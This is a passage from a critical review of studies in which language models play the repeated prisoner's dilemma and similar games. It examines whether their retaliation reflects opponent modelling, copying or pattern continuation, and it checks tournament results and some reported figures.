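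In the prisoner's dilemma matches played for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, the models' written reasoning considered the opponent's thinking less often after a defection than after cooperation. Gemini retaliated 84.9% of the time even when its reasoning did not consider the opponent's thinking. This counts against opponent modelling as the usual cause of retaliation, which looks more like a reflex. However, a model may represent its opponent internally without writing about it.

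The DeepSeek result is also limited, because it comes from one fairly small model playing opponents that never change their strategy. The prompt described the opponent as "fixed", which could suggest that it doesn't react. The model was also asked to think about what the opponent was likely to do, so if it formed a view of the opponent, it was partly following instructions.

### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

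A model can predict its partner's moves very well and still respond badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately in *Position*, which argues that current tests of whether language models understand other minds are broken. Models played 100-round games against partners that always made the same move, and against tit-for-tat. They recorded how often a model predicted the partner's move and how many points per round it lost compared with the best possible play. The prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as the GPT-4 experiments: 8 points each if both cooperate, 5 each if both defect, and 10 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

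Against partners that always made the same move, Mixtral 8x7B correctly predicted 97.8% of their moves but lost 0.95 points a round. If it had made the best reply to its own predictions, it would have lost only 0.10.

Riemer and colleagues treat this loss as a failure to adapt, but tit-for-tat would do no better. It gives up 2 points a round by cooperating with the constant cooperator, and it loses 5 points once against the constant defector. If the two partners are equally common, tit-for-tat loses 1.03 points a round on average. A loss of about 1 point could therefore mean that a model ignores its partner or that it never defects first. Nor does a loss of zero show that a model has formed a view of its partner, because defection is the best reply to both fixed partners and a model that always defects loses nothing.

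Rock-paper-scissors avoids this problem, because the best move depends on the partner and no move is cooperative. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves correctly but still lost 0.54 points a round, where a win is worth 1 point more than a tie. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the model in the reasoning study, lost only 0.07. It was adapting to its partner, which agrees with the finding that such models can adjust to a simple opponent when they reason.

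The tit-for-tat partner is a better test of the copying rule. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift would all cooperate with it throughout and lose almost nothing, while constant defection loses about 3 points a round. These are the losses in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Mistral Large 2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a move only | 2.77 | 2.58 | 1.07 |
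| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 2.76 | 2.66 | 2.60 |
| Adds three examples of good reasoning | 2.57 | 0.42 | 1.80 |
| Includes one plan the model wrote earlier | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.38 |
| Includes three such plans | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.21 |

Most of these losses are close to the loss from constant defection, so the models must have defected against a partner that never defects first. Copying the partner's last move or recalling tit-for-tat can't produce those defections. Good opponent modelling can't either, because a player that recognised its partner would have cooperated until near the end.

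The last two rows vary what the paper calls memory size, which is the number of the model's own plans stored in the prompt. It doesn't change how many rounds the model can see. Storing three plans instead of one reduced the loss by 0.10 to 0.17 points, a small gain compared with what remained. (For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the paper prints a loss of 4.79 against tit-for-tat. That can't be right with these payoffs, because even a constant defector earns at least 5 points a round and the most anyone can average is about 8.)

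Another experiment gives some support to pattern continuation. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its fixed partner was about to do and asked it to maximise its points, but it still lost 0.77 points a round. When they removed the record of past rounds, the loss fell to 0.21. The model already knew its partner's next move, so the record must have affected its choice in some way other than helping it predict that move. The model may have been repeating its own earlier moves. But removing the payoffs and keeping the record reduced the loss almost as much, to 0.24, which pattern continuation doesn't predict. Riemer and colleagues attribute the losses to difficulty reasoning over long prompts.

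### The same prompt, two kinds of game

The evidence that models continue a pattern is stronger outside the prisoner's dilemma. *LLMs are Greedy Agents (2025)* describes tasks in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The researchers repeated one action up to 100 times in the model's record and found a "frequency bias", a tendency to choose the most common action even when its reward was low. Further training on rewards reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

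Models can also weigh the latest result heavily. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns (2025)*, their choices matched those of a simple recency-based player 78% to 91% of the time on average, more closely than people's choices did. Neither study had an opponent to punish, so these habits could produce behavior that resembles retaliation or a grudge without any reaction to another player.

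A similar habit may explain an odd result with Mixtral. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) had Mixtral play 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random with a fixed probability. The prompt presented the game as a choice between two investment projects, green and blue. Mixtral defected more often against opponents that defected more often. Copying the opponent's last move would make this relationship a straight line, but it was a roughly S-shaped curve that flattened once the opponent defected about 40% of the time. The curve explained 73% of the variation.

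Mixtral's games against an opponent that never defected fell into two clusters. Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in one cluster and about 80% in the other. Copying can't explain the second cluster, because there was no defection to copy. Chojnacki attributes the split to the small amount of randomness in the model's answers, since the prompt and the opponent's moves were the same in every game.

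That randomness could decide the opening moves, but something else must make the difference last. The opponent's moves were fixed, so only the model's own moves could vary. If Mixtral happened to defect early, its next prompt would show that defection, and continuing the pattern would mean defecting again. Opponent modelling can also explain the split, because an early defection reveals that the opponent doesn't retaliate. Mixtral could then exploit the opponent, whereas if it had only cooperated, its prompt would contain no evidence that it could defect without retaliation.

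Against opponents that sometimes defected, Mixtral tended to start by defecting and switch to cooperation if the opponent was cooperating. If the opponent's first moves were defections, Mixtral defected more for the rest of the game. This lasting effect rules out simply copying the opponent's last move, but it fits both a fixed first impression of the opponent and a habit of defecting.

### Recalling the game or reacting to its words

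Recall is hard to test because a model can recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs alone, though changing the labels helps a little. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds. When asked only for a move, Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round if the choices were called Cooperate and Defect. Removing the name of the game or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but neutral labels ended the automatic cooperation.

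This result suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words matters more than any memory of Axelrod's tournaments, because a model that had recognised the game would have had the same reason to cooperate under neutral labels. The result is about cooperation when nobody defects, so it does not show whether recall plays a part in retaliation.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also studied the smaller Llama 3 8B and could tell from its internal state, at every layer, whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting. But switching off the five components that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.04. Those components therefore did little to turn this information into a choice, though others may have done so.

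Riemer and colleagues report that in the partner experiments, models often did better in early rounds and worse in later ones when the actions had their real names instead of J and F. This could be because the names prompt models to recall a reasonable way to start but then make it harder for them to adjust to the partner.

A model can also use a strategy it recalls to model its opponent. The DeepSeek model considered in its reasoning whether its opponent was "using a Tit-for-Tat strategy", so it used a published strategy to describe the other player rather than to guide its own play.

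### Records that would separate the explanations

The test for a longer memory described earlier, in which two records differ only in the opponent's earlier moves, can also help separate these explanations. Six rounds are enough:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in both records | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| Opponent in record A | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Opponent in record B | C | C | C | C | C | C |

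In record A the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and in record B it always cooperates. A model that copies the last move would cooperate after both. A model that continues the pattern of its own moves would act the same after both. A player that models its opponent and plays for points should cooperate after A and defect after B. A player that punishes past defections should do the reverse, because only the opponent in A has ever defected.

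An experimenter could test pattern continuation directly by stating the opponent's strategy in the prompt and varying the model's own earlier moves. If the model is told that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, old moves add no information about the opponent's strategy, so any effect they have must have another cause. Running both tests with familiar and neutral labels would show whether the wording matters. The experimenter would also have to delete any notes the model wrote earlier.

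Chojnacki measured how likely the small model Gemma-2B was to defect after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. The two players' moves vary independently across those histories, so one could estimate from the data how much each player's past moves affect the model's next move. The paper doesn't report that estimate, and its plots group the histories by how many times each player defected.

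## Language models in Axelrod-style tournaments

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a head-to-head match, because it got most of the other programs to cooperate with it. A language model that does well in a tournament may have succeeded the same way, but it may also have gained by defecting first or faced opponents that almost all cooperated anyway. Researchers can't tell which from its score alone, so they also need to know what it did after each outcome and which opponents it played.

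### Models among ten classic programs

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments and collected 31,949 decisions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, an OpenAI model and a Gemini model. The programs included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift and a Bayesian program, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. The tournaments used Axelrod's payoffs, and the models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round.

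Each tournament had five phases. After every phase, the software multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its average score divided by the average for all strategies. It then rounded the results to whole numbers and adjusted them to keep the total at 24.

The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many copies were left in the last phase and where the two models ranked by score among the twelve strategies.

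| Models | Chance of ending | OpenAI copies (rank) | Gemini copies (rank) | Tit-for-tat copies | Most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 (7th) | 2 (8th) | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift, 6 |
| Older | 25% | 2 (7th) | 2 (9th) | 3 | Tit-for-tat, 3 |
| Newer | 10% | 3 (6th) | 2 (7th) | 2 | Bayesian, 7 |
| Newer | 25% | 2 (8th) | 2 (4th) | 2 | No change |
| Newer | 75% | 0 (7th) | 16 (4th) | 0 | Gemini, 16 |
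| Newer, with a random player added back each phase | 10% | 2 (8th) | 3 (7th) | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat, 4 each |

The models survived in all but one tournament, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call them highly competitive, but survival was not very demanding. Because of the rounding, a strategy with two copies had to score about 13% below average to lose one and about 12% above average to gain one. This may be why nothing changed in the 25% tournament with the newer models, which the paper calls an equilibrium "sweet spot". By score, the models finished between fourth and ninth. Each tournament was run only once, so a difference of one copy or one rank means little.

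Gemini's one big success came from defecting from the start, not from retaliation. Each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and took over two thirds of the population. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in that tournament and died out. After a betrayal it defected five times out of six, although the paper calls its play unconditional cooperation. This retaliation did not help because the matches then ended. Ordinary tit-for-tat died out in the same phase.

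### Cooperation after each outcome

The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All the models in the study were small or old even in September 2025, when the paper's current version appeared. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, dates from March 2024.

These are the newer models' cooperation rates after each outcome, with the two differences that define retaliation:

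| Player | Tournament | CC | CD | DC | DD | CC − CD | DC − DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tit-for-tat* | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10%, random player added back | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | Three models | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
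| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10%, random player added back | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three models | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Three models | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

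Gemini retaliated almost every time it was betrayed. Once it had defected, it usually kept defecting whether or not its opponent had cooperated, which is much closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini also retaliated. It was more likely than Gemini to resume cooperating when its opponent did, but in three of the four tournaments it still kept defecting most of the time. Claude kept cooperating after most betrayals.

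These rates average over many records, as Pal and colleagues pointed out, and also over different opponents. GPT-4o mini forgave 47% of betrayals in the three-model tournament and 16% in the ordinary 10% tournament. Either its play changed with the set of opponents, or different opponents betrayed it.

The rates also leave out the opening move, which seems to have mattered for Gemini. In the 10% tournament, the newer Gemini cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have defected first. Since Gemini almost never defected after mutual cooperation, it probably opened many of those matches with a defection.

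Stronger retaliation did not reliably bring more success. In the three-model tournament, Gemini retaliated most and finished with six copies, but Claude, which retaliated least, finished with five, ahead of GPT-4o mini with three. The Bayesian program also finished with six copies, and its second difference, 0.45, was higher than any model's.

The models knew about tit-for-tat. In one match with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds and decided to cooperate, saying it was following tit-for-tat. But the table shows that Gemini rarely followed the strategy after a defection.

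### A tournament with 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Mukul Singh, Arjun Radhakrishna and Sumit Gulwani had language models play against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pair played 20 times. The paper reports that the models matched or outperformed the best classic strategies, and that they were nice, provocable and generous.

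The published results don't include enough detail to check either claim. The paper doesn't name the models or print a ranking. It summarizes the results as an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" but doesn't explain how a player can win more than once in a round. The table of traits covers only classic strategies, has no column for niceness, and contains at least one clear error. It gives a retaliation score of 0 and a forgiveness score of 100 to the version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. That strategy copies every defection, so the two scores should be reversed.

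Singh and colleagues also count any defection that follows an opponent's defection as retaliation, so a player that always defects scores 100%, as it would on Monoli and colleagues' measure.

Only one result bears on whether the models played tit-for-tat. Their wins and their lead in points both grew as matches went on. Tit-for-tat can't build a lead, so the models must have been doing something else, such as exploiting opponents that don't retaliate.

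### When the opponent changes strategy

Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy mid-match. The best model took 3.7 rounds on average to adapt, and ten human participants took 5.4. The paper's abstract accordingly says that models match or surpass people, but its introduction says that models adapt more slowly.

Adapting within a few rounds doesn't show that a model has worked out what its opponent is doing, because tit-for-tat adapts faster just by copying its opponent's last move. The table shows how many rounds three simple players take to change their own move after an opponent that has always made one move switches permanently to the other.

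| Player's rule | Opponent starts defecting | Opponent starts cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last move (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | Never changes |
| Do what the opponent did in most of the last seven rounds | 4 | 4 |

If the paper's measure is comparable, the model took almost three rounds longer to adapt than tit-for-tat, and about as long as a player that follows the majority of recent moves. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't specify exactly when a player counts as having adapted. It reports an adaptation time of 2.1 rounds even against opponents that never switched.

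The model also retaliated less than tit-for-tat would. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection, the model's cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points and then slowly recovered. Tit-for-tat's cooperation would fall from 100% to zero and stay there if an opponent that had always cooperated began to always defect.

The other figures from this experiment should be read with caution. Against fixed opponents, the model reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of its moves and earned 4.25. That score is impossible if it means points per round. A player earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so a player that cooperates 81.4% of the time can average at most 3.37.

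A better test would switch the opponent to a pattern that copying handles badly. Against a program that alternates between cooperation and defection, tit-for-tat is always one move behind, so it scores 0 and 5 in turn and averages 2.5, while always defecting averages 3. Payne and Alloui-Cros give an example in which Gemini detected this alternation. The opponent had just cooperated, so tit-for-tat would have cooperated next, but Gemini predicted a defection and defected. That goes beyond copying, although Gemini had also defected in the previous five rounds and grim trigger would have made the same move.

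### Writing a strategy instead of playing

A model can also enter a tournament by writing a complete strategy beforehand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies that were aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They used three kinds of prompt and collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt. GPT-4o then turned the strategy descriptions into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

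Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. They did well against eleven human-written programs, while the aggressive strategies did poorly. This is the clearest case of models succeeding in a tournament with something like tit-for-tat.

But writing a strategy is a different task from playing one. The program applies the same rule in round 900 as in round 2, whereas a model that chooses each move reads a new prompt every time. Writing a strategy may also lead a model to draw on the published literature. Willis and colleagues found that the strategies were based on game theory even when the prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation without using the vocabulary of games.

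GPT-4o wrote strategies that resembled tit-for-tat, but when Pal and colleagues showed it single rounds and asked for a move, it played grim trigger. The prompts differed in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model plays the strategy it would recommend.

The strategies the models wrote also departed from tit-for-tat against hostile opponents. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 points a round against its aggressive ones, which averaged 2.09. At that rate, the cooperative strategies would finish 1,000 rounds about 540 points behind, whereas tit-for-tat would finish at most 5 behind. Claude's cooperative strategies were much harder to exploit, losing by only about 0.01 points a round.

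In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. This is a hard test for tit-for-tat, as the table of long-run averages for two copies of a strategy shows:

| Both players use | Points per round with 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.89 |
| Forgiver | 2.65 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10% version) | 2.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 1.29 |

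GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged between 2.61 and 2.74 points against each other, depending on the prompt, so they must have been considerably better than tit-for-tat at recovering from mistakes. With the basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 without flipped moves but 2.07 with them, which is less than tit-for-tat would average. Flipped moves may have hurt Claude's strategies more because they often compared the two players' total scores, so an accidental loss could affect their play long afterwards.

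The average of 2.07 doesn't establish that about half of the rounds ended in mutual defection, as Willis and colleagues infer. If only one player defected in half the rounds, as happens between two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, mutual defection in about a third of rounds would give the same average. Claude's average rose to 2.51 when the prompt first described the situation as a real-world scenario, so its difficulty with mistakes depended partly on the prompt's wording.

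Accidentally flipped moves also helped aggressive strategies spread. The researchers simulated populations of twelve players in which high scorers were more likely to be copied, starting with equal numbers of players with each attitude. If scores made no difference, aggressive players would take over in a third of the simulations. When Claude had criticised and revised its strategies before they were coded, aggressive players took over in 16% of simulations without flipped moves and 37% with them. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognise, so it is less clear when to retaliate.

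### A field with almost nothing to punish

Pal and colleagues held tournaments between the strategies they had inferred from single prompts. They calculated each pair's average score from the strategies' cooperation probabilities, without having the models play the matches. They did this for fifteen versions of the experiment, which had different payoffs, stopping probabilities or wording. Claude's strategy, usually Forgiver, won twelve of the fifteen tournaments when each strategy also played a copy of itself, and eleven when strategies played only each other. It finished in the top three every time.

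The margins of these wins can be tiny, which makes them less impressive. In the baseline version, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792, where each total is the sum of a model's average scores per round in five pairings. Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama all opened with cooperation and always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so they never defected against one another and earned exactly 3 points a round when paired with each other.

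The only source of defection was Gemini, which opened with it 18% of the time. The ranking therefore depended on what happened after that one early betrayal. The same calculation shows how three simple strategies would have scored against these five:

| Strategy | Total against the five models' strategies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.98 |
| Claude | 14.98 |
| Llama | 14.97 |
| GPT-4o | 14.85 |
| *Always cooperate* | 14.82 |
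| *Tit-for-tat* | 14.76 |
| Gemini | 14.55 |
| *Always defect* | 12.00 |

A player that never retaliated would have scored more than tit-for-tat. After Gemini's opening defection, tit-for-tat and Gemini never both cooperated in the same round. Forgiver returned to mutual cooperation with Gemini because it cooperated after mutual defection, as Gemini did 42% of the time. Recovering from an early defection therefore earned more points in this tournament than retaliating.

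The low score for always defecting shows that the models' strategies punished persistent defection. But no persistent defector took part, so the tournament did not test Forgiver's weakness against constant defection.

Besides the fifteen tournaments, Pal and colleagues calculated a few with hostile fields, using the strategies that models chose after competitive instructions. The instruction to think about winning made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost all the time. In that tournament, Llama's grim trigger won with 9.10 points, ahead of GPT-5 with 8.21. It lost little to the defectors because it retaliated after one betrayal, and it earned about 3 points a round with GPT-5 and with its own copy.

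Retaliation worked for Llama here only because Llama could also cooperate with a copy of itself. When told to get more points than the other agent, the other four models defected almost all the time. Llama still came first with 6.88 points, but 3 of those came from playing itself, and without that match it would have come last. Neither result is evidence for grim trigger over tit-for-tat, since both strategies make the same moves against a player that always defects.

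### When partners change

Tit-for-tat depends on meeting the same opponent again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with a fixed partner to games in which players met a new, randomly chosen partner every round. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. On the whole, these models are much newer than those in the evolutionary tournaments.

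The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. The prompt showed the current partner's last three rounds, even if that partner had played them with someone else. In one version with changing partners, it also showed how the current partner's earlier partners had behaved in their own previous games.

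Each score below is an average across all four games. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner every round, with the earlier partners' records too | 0.23 |

Repetition made a large difference, but about half of its benefit disappeared when partners changed. The extra information about earlier partners did not help, though in principle it should, because it lets a player tell someone who exploited a cooperator from someone who punished a defector. The difference between the last two scores is small compared with their reported margins, so the information may have had no effect.

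When a new partner had defected in its previous round, the models punished it by defecting 80% to 100% of the time. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the player copies what its partner last did to somebody else.

Copying alone can't explain why cooperation was so low. In a two-player game where everyone copies their new partner's last move, each defection leads to exactly one defection in the next round, so the level of cooperation never changes. One cause was the opening round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where the models other than Gemini made the uncooperative choice 50% to 100% of the time before they had any record to respond to. The models were also less cooperative towards partners who had just cooperated than towards partners with no record.

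In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, raising the number of visible rounds from two to four, or the chance of another round from 70% to 90%, made little difference. Neither change would affect tit-for-tat either. But these ranges are narrow, and in *The Memory Curse* the largest effects appeared with much longer records.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models scored best. With fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so the models that came to dominate cooperated almost fully with each other. Populations of tit-for-tat players, grim trigger players or Forgivers, each made up of a single strategy, would do the same.
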